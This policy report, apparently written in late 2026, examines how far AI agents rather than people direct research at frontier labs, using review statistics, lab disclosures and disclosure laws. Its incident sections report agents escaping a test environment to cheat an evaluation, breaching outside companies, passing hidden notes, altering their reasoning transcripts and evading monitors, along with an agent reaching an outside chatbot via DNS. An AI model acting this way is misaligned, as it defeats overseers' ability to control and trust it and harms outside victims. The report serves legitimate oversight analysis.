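| Type of pull request | Reviewed by a person, early 2024 | Reviewed by a person, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
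| No AI traces | 77–78% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| AI traces | None found | 71% | None found | 1.4 |
| Fleet accounts | 44–55% | 20% | 1.4–2.2 | 0.8 |

For ordinary contributors, a person still looked at most changes but left less than half as many comments per line. A lab that reported only the share of changes that a person reviewed would have missed this. The finding that changes with AI traces were reviewed less often is less certain, because it disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted projects by their number of core contributors.

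Fleet accounts received far fewer comments per line than other accounts throughout. The fall in their review rate is partly due to which projects were in the sample, since people still reviewed 44% of fleet changes in June 2026 in repositories active in every quarter studied. In the later period, only 3–7% of fleet pull requests had any comment on a line of code, compared with 20–26% of other pull requests.

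Comments per line fell mostly because changes got longer, and only partly because reviewers wrote fewer comments on each change. The monthly figures imply that a reviewed change without AI traces drew about 1.45 comments in early 2024 and 1.1 in June 2026, a drop of about a quarter. Over the same period, the average length of such a change rose from roughly 370 lines to 600. The line counts include automatically generated files, which reviewers might have skipped in 2024 too. The code may also have improved and needed fewer comments. Still, if the extra lines matter, people are probably giving each line less attention.

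It is unclear how far this carries over to a frontier lab. Bodkin and colleagues point out that open-source contributors may have reasons to hide their use of AI. The scale is also very different. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, so their reviewers might be under much more pressure than those in the sample. On the other hand, a lab can pay people to review, run AI monitors over everything, and have colleagues discuss a change in a meeting without leaving a written comment. The public projects show that human attention can decline while the review rate stays flat, which is a reason to ask a lab for more than its review rate, but they are not evidence that this has happened at any particular lab.

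### Hiring and public remarks

Outsiders can use job advertisements and professional profiles to track a lab's hiring and headcount. A lab that stopped recruiting research engineers while buying more and more compute would probably be handing their work to AI agents. But a lab could also keep hiring, or keep its headcount steady, while automating heavily. Job titles don't help much either, because the same advertisement for a "research scientist" could describe someone who chooses the questions a team studies or someone who spends the day approving what agents propose.

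Researchers' public writing is more specific. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote in 2026: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." He added that colleagues throughout the company increasingly depend on models even to see what is going on. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, wrote that staff have little choice but to ask one copy of a model to read what another has produced. He described this as a recent change and said people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

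In July 2026, Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, published a ladder of AI adoption. He placed Anthropic on the third step, where people intervene only in exceptional cases, and said it was pushing toward the fourth. On the fourth step, Claude starts most of the agents, while people "steer by intent and monitor by exception". This matters for who sets direction as well as who reviews the work, because whoever starts an agent usually decides what it should work on.

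Such remarks deserve some weight, especially the unflattering ones, since a researcher gains little by admitting that he no longer reads the code. Cherny has more to gain from his, because his company sells the agents whose independence he describes. All of these are informal statements by individuals whose habits may not be typical of their labs.

Taken at face value, they would contradict a lab's claim that its researchers read the code they are responsible for, but not a claim that people direct the research. People have long considered the head of a large laboratory to be in charge even though she reads little code. But she could rely on engineers who had written the code and could explain it to her. If those engineers now rely on a model's summary, there may be no one left who can do that.

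### When something goes wrong in public

Outsiders sometimes notice what agents do outside the lab. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The Fortune article *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) traces what came out over the following weeks.

The victim established that the attack had happened and that an AI agent had carried it out. By July 21 OpenAI had said the agents were its own, and Fortune reported that they had escaped a test environment to cheat on an internal evaluation. On July 29 Fortune reported that the agents had also breached a second company, and on August 6 it reported that they had been passing notes to one another for months beforehand. OpenAI's technical report, which Fortune covered on August 26, showed that the company's monitoring had failed to flag what the agents were doing.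 OpenAI also said it had deliberately left safeguards off for the test.

METR also carried out a short independent investigation of how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. Such questions are hard to answer without the lab's help. Hugging Face could see an intruder on its own systems, but finding out what the agents had done beforehand, and why, presumably required the agents' records. Gioino quotes Sam Manning, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, as saying that the agents had tried to cover their tracks and modify the transcripts of their reasoning. Gioino also quotes Alan Chan, another GovAI researcher, who called the AI tools that investigators used to review the records "super, super unreliable".

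The incident would contradict any claim that OpenAI's staff knew what all its agents were doing, or that its monitors would have alerted them. It is much weaker evidence about who was choosing the research, because the agents could have done all of this even if people had designed the evaluation, approved it and planned to study the results.

Incidents also become known only if agents affect someone outside the lab who notices, or if the lab voluntarily discloses them. Anthropic said in July that Claude models had hacked three companies during its own tests, and outsiders can't tell how many other episodes ended without a victim. A data filter that trains the next model to bluff without anyone noticing would probably never become an incident.

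A quarter without a public incident is much weaker evidence about a lab's oversight than a quarter with one. Suppose a lab with poor oversight has a 30% chance of a public incident in any quarter, and a lab with good oversight has a 5% chance. If the two are equally likely at the start, an incident raises the probability of poor oversight from 50% to 86%, while a quiet quarter lowers it only to 42%. A long run of quiet quarters would lower it further, but even a perfect record would show only that the lab's AI agents had caused no visible trouble, because agents that chose every research question and behaved well would leave the same record as agents that followed a human plan.

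## What labs publish about their own research

Anthropic and OpenAI both published detailed figures in 2026 on the share of their research that AI agents do. Outsiders could not have collected most of these figures, because they come from the labs' own usage logs, code and staff. Both labs published voluntarily, and each decided what to measure.

Anthropic reports how much of its AI R&D is done by agents, how well it oversees those agents, and how it divides its compute. OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* on September 6, 2026. A second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, followed on November 18.

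### Anthropic's automation levels

Anthropic graded its AI R&D work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 to AL5. At AL4, "AI leads", an agent does most of a task from a high-level request. According to figures that Pistillo and colleagues quote, Claude led 26% of the lab's AI R&D in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3, "AI collaborates", or above. Anthropic found no part of the measured work in which Claude operated fully autonomously.

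If over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and AI led 26%, then at least 64% was at AL3, where a person still makes the choices along the way. Taken at face value, these figures support the claim that people directed most of Anthropic's research in August. But about a quarter of the work had moved past AL3 in only six months.

A Claude model estimated these shares by grading Anthropic's 378 task categories, so they depend on how it treated borderline cases. If a tenth of the work it graded AL3, the level just below AI-led, belonged one level higher, the true AI-led share would be about 32% rather than 26%. If every category counted equally, 26% would be about 98 categories, but those could take up far more or far less than 26% of the lab's time or compute. An outside assessor could check the grading with fairly little effort by having people grade a random sample of categories from the same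 records.

Anthropic also reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August. If they all worked around the clock, they would put in 720,000 hours a day, the same as 90,000 people working eight hours each. Many of them may be waiting for human input, though. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic finding that Claude sessions are idle around 80% of the time for this reason.

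That idle time is decent evidence that people still steer much of the work, since somebody has to supply the input. It also shows how much faster a lab could work by removing them. A session that spends 80% of its time waiting could finish five times as fast without the waits.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes human attention as the bottleneck on what agents produce. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Staff are instead building tools to help them keep track of the agents. This finding makes it harder for the lab to claim that people understand what they approve, which is a reason to believe the finding.

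### OpenAI's agent-workdays and success rates

OpenAI compares how long its agents run with how long its staff work, counting eight hours of running time as one agent-workday. Before June, its research organization used fewer agent-workdays than human workdays. In mid-August, it used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. By November the ratio had reached 5.7, according to Pistillo and colleagues.

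Wilmers and colleagues found a similar-looking ratio at Anthropic, where agent hours outnumbered employees' hours by 6 to 1 in August. But they counted only interactive agents, presumably the ones people work with directly, and included employees outside research. OpenAI's ratio covers only its research organization, counts managers and infrastructure staff there as researchers, and misses some agent use because the tools change so quickly. It also doesn't distinguish between agents that run all night on a hopeless idea and agents that solve a hard problem.

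OpenAI's success rates are more informative. An AI classifier reviews the agents' sessions, estimates how long each task would take a person, and judges whether the agent succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but agents still needed a lot of steering. Someone intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

*OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) gives a 46% success rate for November on delegated tasks that take people two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). Udinmwen describes the 46% as the share of tasks that agents finished without human help. If so, outsiders can't compare it directly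 with September's success rates, which included tasks where a person had stepped in.

The intervention rate is probably a better measure of human direction than the success rate, because an intervention means that a person noticed something and changed the agent's course. But the rate could fall either because agents need less correction or because people have stopped watching closely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a similar measure, the rate at which staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude. This rate fell steadily for a year, and Anthropic treats the decline as evidence that Claude's code works.

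Anthropic also has a Claude model judge whether each session succeeded, meaning that the agent clearly did the task without needing corrections. By this measure, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. If an engineer accepted flawed code without reading it and the judge missed the flaw, the session could be counted as a success.

OpenAI leaves out sessions whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. Suppose the classifier labeled 300 of 1,000 sessions as successes, 300 as failures and 400 as unclear. The published success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. This matters especially for research, because the unclear sessions are likely to include those where a person most needs to understand what the agent did.

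### OpenAI's claim that people set its priorities

OpenAI states in its September report that its staff still choose what the research concentrates on and which findings are worth following up, and that people make the decisions about scaling up, pausing and deploying its systems.

The closest thing to a measurement of who sets priorities is a breakdown of what the agents write. OpenAI sorted this text into the categories of Epoch AI's task list and found that high-level planning was still a minimal share in August. This is weak evidence that humans set the priorities, because choosing a direction takes very few words. An agent could propose a new way of training models in one paragraph and then write a hundred thousand lines of code to try it, and nearly all of its output would count as coding.

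There is better evidence that people at OpenAI can stop work. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the lab temporarily shut down a service its training depended on. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. On August 7 it restricted work with one of those models, Astra, because of early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities.

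In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analyzed, Astra-class models used 59.2% less computing power in the week after the August restriction. Other models used 17.2% more, which made up for about 85% of the fall and implies that total use fell by only about 2%. The restriction apparently worked as intended for Astra, but much of the computing power moved to other experiments.

A pause disrupts work and shows up in usage data, so it is more convincing than a general statement that people are in charge. But outsiders still have to trust OpenAI's data. The pause is also much stronger evidence about authorization than about who chose the experiments that ran before and after it.

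### How much agent activity people read

Anthropic doesn't report how many transcripts its agents produce. (A transcript is the stored record of what an agent did and wrote during a task.) But Pistillo and colleagues were able to estimate the number from figures that Anthropic does publish. Its AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week as potentially harmful, and these are roughly one to two of every thousand. If the monitors flag two per thousand, the weekly total is

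$$\frac{100{,}000}{0.002} = 50\ \text{million}$$

and if they flag one per thousand, it is

$$\frac{100{,}000}{0.001} = 100\ \text{million}$$

People read about 50 transcripts a week, which come from the flagged ones after AI has filtered and summarized them. The share that people read is therefore between

$$\frac{50}{100{,}000{,}000} = 0.00005\% \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{50}{50{,}000{,}000} = 0.0001\%$$

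That is one transcript in every one to two million. Even among the flagged transcripts, people read only one in 2,000.

The inputs are rounded and come from two different Anthropic documents, so the true share could easily be double or half this estimate. Only a much larger error would change the conclusion that people read a very small share of the transcripts. They would have to read between 5,000 and 10,000 a week to reach even 0.01%.

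If the 30,000 agents Anthropic counted produced all of these transcripts while running around the clock, each agent would finish one every three to six minutes. Fifty transcripts would therefore cover roughly two and a half to five hours of one agent's time.

The 0.0001% estimate covers only safety review on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, so it isn't the share of agents' work that any human sees. It leaves out other platforms, where people may read a larger or smaller share. It also leaves out ordinary code review and everything else that staff read for their work. An engineer who studies an agent's code before accepting it doesn't add to the 50, nor does a researcher who corrects an agent halfway through an experiment.

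People probably do a good deal of this everyday reading, given how long sessions wait for human input, but its quality is uncertain. Pistillo and colleagues quote a lab's warning that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". Anthropic also has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes to its code. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. The lab's checks at the time had missed all of these bugs.

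A low rate of safety review may be sensible if the monitors are good at choosing what people read, but people can't make up for weak monitors by reading a few more transcripts. Suppose 1,000 transcripts a week contained sabotage that no monitor flagged. Reviewers who read only flagged transcripts would find none of it, and if they read 50 transcripts at random instead, they would have at best about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding any.

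OpenAI's reporting implies that it escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' transcripts for further review. That is 10 to 200 times the Anthropic estimate, but the comparison means little. OpenAI's figure dates from March 2026 and counts escalated transcripts, while Anthropic's counts transcripts that people read. The labs may also divide the same amount of work into different numbers of transcripts.

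### A run that took 2.5 hours to stop

OpenAI also publishes reports on individual cases of misbehavior by its agents. In one from September 2026, an agent used DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses, to reach a chatbot outside the company. Pistillo and colleagues report that this incident was flagged within 15 minutes, went to a human reviewer three minutes later and was stopped 2.5 hours after that.

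Nearly all of the delay came after a person began reviewing the case. Pistillo and colleagues infer from another OpenAI document that the lab expects reviewers either to dismiss a flag quickly or to pause the agent within 30 minutes. If that applied here, stopping the agent took about five times as long as it should have. The reviewer may have needed the time to work out what the agent was doing, or to find someone with authority to end the run.

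An outsider can learn more about human control from this case than from most of the averages, because the timings show which step was slow. But OpenAI decides which cases to write up, and it can't write up the ones that neither its monitors nor its staff noticed.

Anthropic's reviews are slower. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the lab reported that people almost always review a transcript within a week after it is created, or within a few days when a model is newly deployed. A review that comes days later can help the lab find a pattern of bad behavior or fix a monitor, but it can't stop an agent that needs only an hour to do damage.

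### Case studies and staff surveys

Anthropic has published an unusually clear account of who did what in the project where agents designed all the experiments. The project studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much each team closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute.

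People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, while the agents proposed the hypotheses and tested them. An outsider can therefore see exactly which parts of the work people directed, which a company-wide average doesn't show. But Anthropic presumably chose a project that made its agents look good, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

The lab also tested whether Claude could make the small, everyday decisions about what a researcher should do next. It found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. Anthropic's best model from November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64%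 in April 2026.

These scores don't show that Claude has better research judgment than Anthropic's staff, because the lab picked moments when the researcher's choice could have been better. Anthropic says Claude still has large gaps in its ability to choose goals. But if scores like these keep rising, the lab will have a stronger reason to let agents make such choices, and the test won't show whether it has.

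Staff surveys are weaker evidence. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. Respondents had to imagine doing the same projects without AI, which gets harder the longer it has been since they worked that way. One employee quoted in the same essay hadn't written any code for about five months.

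The poll also asked about output, so even accurate answers would reveal little about whether humans direct the research. Another employee made a more relevant remark, writing that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." That is one employee's experience, but a survey could ask all staff how often they approve work they couldn't explain. A commenter on the Redwood Research blog suggested that outsiders could write the survey for labs to give their staff, because labs may not know what to ask or have time to think about it. The lab would still run the survey, and employees might be reluctant to tell their employer that they had lost track of their own work.

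### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Most of the public figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI. In their November 2026 review of the evidence, Pistillo and colleagues take all of their automation levels, agent counts and human-review rates from these two labs. They also cite Google DeepMind's June 2026 roadmap for controlling AI agents and Meta's May 2026 safety report on its model Muse Spark, but they give no figure from either company for the share of its research that agents lead or the share of agent activity that people review. They cite no publication by xAI. Google reports that AI writes at least 75% of its new code, but that measures only the quantity of code.

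These companies may have published something that Pistillo and colleagues didn't use. Still, a regulator comparing how humans direct research at the five labs would have little information about three of them.

Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI is also difficult, even though both use Epoch AI's list of research tasks. Anthropic publishes automation levels only as totals for the whole lab. OpenAI doesn't publish them at all, but gives success rates for different kinds of task. Anthropic's 26% is the share of research work that AI leads, while OpenAI's 46% is the share of delegated tasks of a certain length that agents complete. These figures don't show which lab has AI leading more of its research.

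### Why labs publish and what they withhold

Both labs say they publish so that the public can take part in decisions about AI. OpenAI wrote that it wanted to encourage a norm of disclosure and help the field develop shared standards. It also wrote that the law should require companies to publicly track their progress toward self-improving AI. Anthropic argues that people need more information as the world considers slowing AI development. It expects that its own numbers would change if labs coordinated to slow down.

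Labs also publish in response to one another. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the lab's pretraining loss going back to GPT-3.5. He proposed that each lab set limits based partly on this measure, and not cross them until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan replied in December with Anthropic's loss curve. Pretraining loss doesn't measure who directs the research, but if one lab published measures of human oversight, others might respond with theirs.

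Publishing can also help labs sell their agents, so they have more reason to exaggerate what agents can do than to exaggerate how little humans review the agents' work. This makes the unflattering figures on human review somewhat more believable than the impressive ones on productivity.

OpenAI says it withholds some information because it has to balance transparency against security and the protection of proprietary information. When Anthropic redacted parts of an outside assessment by METR, it said the redactions were meant to keep out confidential details that could speed up other developers.

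This is a reasonable argument for keeping research methods secret, but it applies poorly to measures of human direction. A rival couldn't build a better model by learning how many transcripts people read or which decisions Anthropic reserves for humans. Security is a stronger objection in some cases, because details of how the monitors choose what to flag might help an agent or an attacker evade the monitors. A lab could leave out those details and still publish its review rates.

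Labs keep some information private without giving a reason. Shortly before OpenAI's September report, evidence emerged that a swarm of its agents had taken over a page on a German wiki. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had not disclosed the incident. The September report covered agent-workdays, success rates and the response to the Hugging Face attack, so readers could have thought they had a fairly full picture of how well the lab controlled its agents.

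A lab that reports voluntarily can also change a definition or drop a measure once the numbers become awkward, which would interrupt the trend. If AI led 60% of Anthropic's research next spring and the lab stopped publishing that share, outsiders could not work it out from the August figures. OpenAI did update its agent-workday ratio within about three months, and it says it will keep reporting even if no law requires it.

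## What the law makes labs disclose

California's main AI safety law is about catastrophic risk. It covers internal deployment because a model can do damage before its release, and it requires a lab to tell the state what its own staff concluded about that danger. It does not require Anthropic and OpenAI to keep publishing automation figures, or any lab to disclose who chooses its experiments.

### California's SB 53

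The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Only large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must report on internal use.

Nearly everything in the law depends on its definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight", or by evading control. The definition therefore covers a lack of human oversight only when a model commits a cyberattack or serious crime that could lead to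 harm on this scale. Agents could run an entire research program unsupervised without posing a catastrophic risk under this definition, as long as no such incident was foreseeable.

Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company reviews safety before using a model extensively in-house, and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets.

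The word "any" makes the second duty weaker than it looks. A lab has to summarize the assessments it carries out, but the law doesn't specify how many it must carry out or what they should examine. A lab can't skip them, because its framework has to describe how it assesses internal risk and it breaks the law if it ignores its own framework. But the lab writes that framework, and the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures, according to an analysis by California's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). A lab would be bound by a promise to grade the automation level of every line of research, but it could instead promise to "consider the degree of human oversight", which would commit it to very little.

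The public learns even less. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's guide, contrasts California's public transparency reports with the EU's rules, under which companies report directly to regulators. Internal use is an exception in California, because the summaries are exempt from public records requests and only officials who need to know their contents may see them. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on critical safety incidents, but the law doesn't require it to include anything from the summaries.

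Labs have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to subvert monitoring also counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how narrow these criteria are. No deaths or injuries were reported, so the attack would probably qualify only under the deception clause, and a lawyer could dispute even that because the agents were taking part in an evaluation.

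The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about ten minutes of revenue for a lab that takes in $50 billion a year. Only the state's attorney general can sue.

The ban on false statements may matter more. The law bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, but excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. If a lab tells the state that its models are safe to use internally because people choose every experiment, it could be liable if people don't choose them all. A remark in a blog post that "humans direct our research" probably isn't covered, because it doesn't mention catastrophic risk.

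The law may also miss some important models. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A company that has trained even one model above that threshold is covered, but its quarterly summaries need to discuss only the models above it. If the company's research agents run on a smaller, more efficient model below the threshold, it can leave those agents out of the summaries. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition.

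### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law nearly copies California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, the same thresholds and nearly the same list of topics for the safety framework. It also requires labs to send summaries of internal-use assessments at least every three months, unless the state agrees to a longer interval.

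The most important difference for human direction is that New York created an office, inside its Department of Financial Services, that can write rules. The office may consider additional reporting requirements that would "facilitate safety and transparency". Without a new law, it might require labs to report the level of automation for each type of task, or to flag, as Pistillo and colleagues propose, lines of research in which AI leads every task. A lab could challenge such a rule as unrelated to catastrophic risk, but the office could reasonably reply that the law already requires frameworks to address models that circumvent oversight.

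Every large developer also has to file a disclosure statement with the office and renew it at least every two years. The statement must include names, addresses, owners and contacts, which reveal nothing about research, but also "all the information required by the office". From 2028, the office's annual report may contain anything the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so it could include an industry-wide figure on automated research if the office had collected one.

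### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has stricter duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk. That threshold is a tenth of the American one, so it should cover many of the models that SB 53 misses. Companies can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Pistillo and colleagues note that signatories have committed to sharing safety and security reports on their models with the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models.

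The Code's model report describes how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee and evaluate other models. Unlike SB 53's summaries, this description is required whether or not the company thinks the use is dangerous. A lab that used a model to choose experiments for its successor should therefore disclose that use. But a description can be short, and "we use the model to assist our researchers" might cover anything from AL2 to AL4. The Code doesn't require a figure for the share of research that agents lead.

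The Code also has the usual gap in reporting before release, because a company doesn't have to submit its first report on a model until it puts the model on the EU market. Signatories have to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, but a model the lab uses only internally may never need a report.

Maximum fines under the EU AI Act are much larger than in the United States, at 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. To fine a lab for a vague sentence about internal research, the AI Office would first have to show that the sentence violated the Act itself.

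### Auditors that no lab has to hire

California passed a second law, SB 813, in September 2026. It sets up a system for approving independent verification organizations, which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI model risks. CIO Dive reports that the governor signed it together with a bill creating a state registry of AI auditors. Sen. McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls the system voluntary in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

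*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) explicitly does not require developers to hire a verifier or undergo an audit. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to decide who qualifies as a verifier. Approved verifiers must then report each year to the agency and the legislature on their own methods, funding and governance, but not on what they found at any lab. So the law by itself would reveal nothing about who directs a lab's research.

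The law does give labs a small reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues a lab over harm its model caused, the fact that the lab was audited to a recognized standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence. An audit of whether humans direct a lab's research would need a standard for that, and the law lets the agency and its working groups decide whether to look for one.

In November 2026 the same agency advised making automation reporting mandatory. That would be a much bigger change than SB 813, because labs would have to report how far they had automated their research even if they considered the automation perfectly safe. The legislature would have to act on the advice first, and its effect would depend heavily on whether the state required one figure for the whole lab or a breakdown by line of research.

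### The FRONTIER Act

The most ambitious federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), borrows heavily from the state laws, as the table shows. All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Bill, not enacted |
| Who reports on internal use | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same as SB 53 | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
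| Who receives the summaries | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Under secretary of commerce for AI security |
| How often | Every three months, or as the lab decides | Every three months, or as the office agrees | Every three months, or as the under secretary agrees |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million per violation per day |

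Because the bill's penalty is daily, a lab that withheld one summary for 90 days would risk $90 million, compared with $1 million in California. The bill also counts any loss of control of a model as an incident, even if nobody is hurt, so it would very probably have covered the Hugging Face attack.

The largest companies, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would get access to unredacted records, staff and systems, including those involved in internal use, and would report to the government at least every six months. This is the part of the bill most likely to uncover research that no person directs, because the verifier could find such research even if the lab didn't mention it. But the verifier's job would be to judge whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic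 risk. If it learned that agents choose every experiment in some line of research, it would have to report this only if it considered the practice a weakness in the lab's safety measures.

The bill would also let the secretary of commerce temporarily suspend a model's internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, describes it as "still a visibility bill at heart" but with a strong enforcement power.

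The bill has two drawbacks for anyone who wants to know whether humans direct a lab's research. The under secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even if labs learn to train better research agents with less compute. The bill would also override state laws on the same subjects, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law among them. New York's office would probably lose the chance to require automation figures.

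Sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, and the House sent it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that no AI bill had reached the House floor. Pistillo and colleagues still described the act as a proposal in November. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, it lapses and its supporters have to reintroduce it.

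### A bill that asks about human review

A much shorter bill, the *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), comes closest to this report's subject. Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives in August. One reason for the bill, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides's office, is that the public doesn't always see the labs' most advanced systems. PolicyRisk's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* lists the bill as introduced, and it too will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

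The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, tests models before release under agreements with labs. The bill would let NIST sign such an agreement only if the lab agreed to disclose, on request, how much of the research behind the model was done by AI. The disclosure might include any measure the lab already keeps, an estimate of how much AI was used "without human review", and the method behind the estimate. NIST would also have to test how well the model could do AI research by itself.

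Under the bill, a government could ask about human review without first having to argue that the lack of it might kill 50 people. Answering would take the lab little work, because it could hand over figures it already has. But the bill doesn't define "human review", so the manager's signature on the one-page report about the data filter might count. The bill also doesn't require the lab to disclose who chose the research questions.

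Disclosure also depends on labs wanting the agreement. A lab that disliked the questions could decline to sign, and the bill sets no fine for refusing to answer them. NIST would have to ask the questions, and the answers would go to NIST rather than to the public. Still, an official who received this estimate for several models in a row could see whether human review was shrinking.

### Voluntary federal arrangements

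The administration already has ways of learning about models before release. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before the public. Lawfare argued in October that the framework had become a licensing system in practice, because the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw two models. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

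Outsiders can't tell whether government testers know a good deal about how labs use agents or have never asked. Even if the testers do ask, access shortly before release comes too late to show who directed the months of research behind the model.

The White House's Accord on Super Intelligence, from September 2026, isn't an act of Congress, so it can't by itself create fines like those in the state laws. Outsiders could rely more on a lab's promise to keep people in control if the accord also specified what the lab had to report and who could check it.

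Pistillo and colleagues want the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a federal body, to quickly write a reporting standard for automated research. Labs could then report against it to the government in confidence, or include the results in the documents that state laws already require. This would fix much of what is wrong with SB 53, which sets a schedule and a recipient for reports on internal use but no standard for their contents. IFP, an American think tank, wants Congress to pass a transparency law covering how labs manage the risks of automated research, and recommends that labs also publish relevant information voluntarily.

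### The "regulatory capture" objection

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would go beyond disclosure. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. A lab would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

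Of these proposals, only the waiting period would give inspectors time to examine a model before it started work on its successor. But the proposal is only an outline, not a bill, and a waiting period alone wouldn't reveal who directs the research afterward.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry shapes its own regulation to suit itself, typically by backing rules that established companies can afford and newcomers can't. Anthropic already employs people who write risk assessments and deal with outside testers. A company trying to catch up would have to hire such people, and a mandatory wait could hold it back just as it was about to overtake Anthropic.

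One reply to the charge of regulatory capture is that the reporting duties fall mostly on the companies accused of it. A startup with $20 million in revenue owes no quarterly summaries under SB 53, the RAISE Act or the FRONTIER Act, and only the very largest companies would have to hire a licensed verifier. Reporting also takes little extra work for a lab that already measures automation for its own purposes. IFP says new policies shouldn't systematically disadvantage the more cautious companies. Today's voluntary system arguably does, because a lab that publishes unflattering figures invites criticism that a silent competitor avoids.

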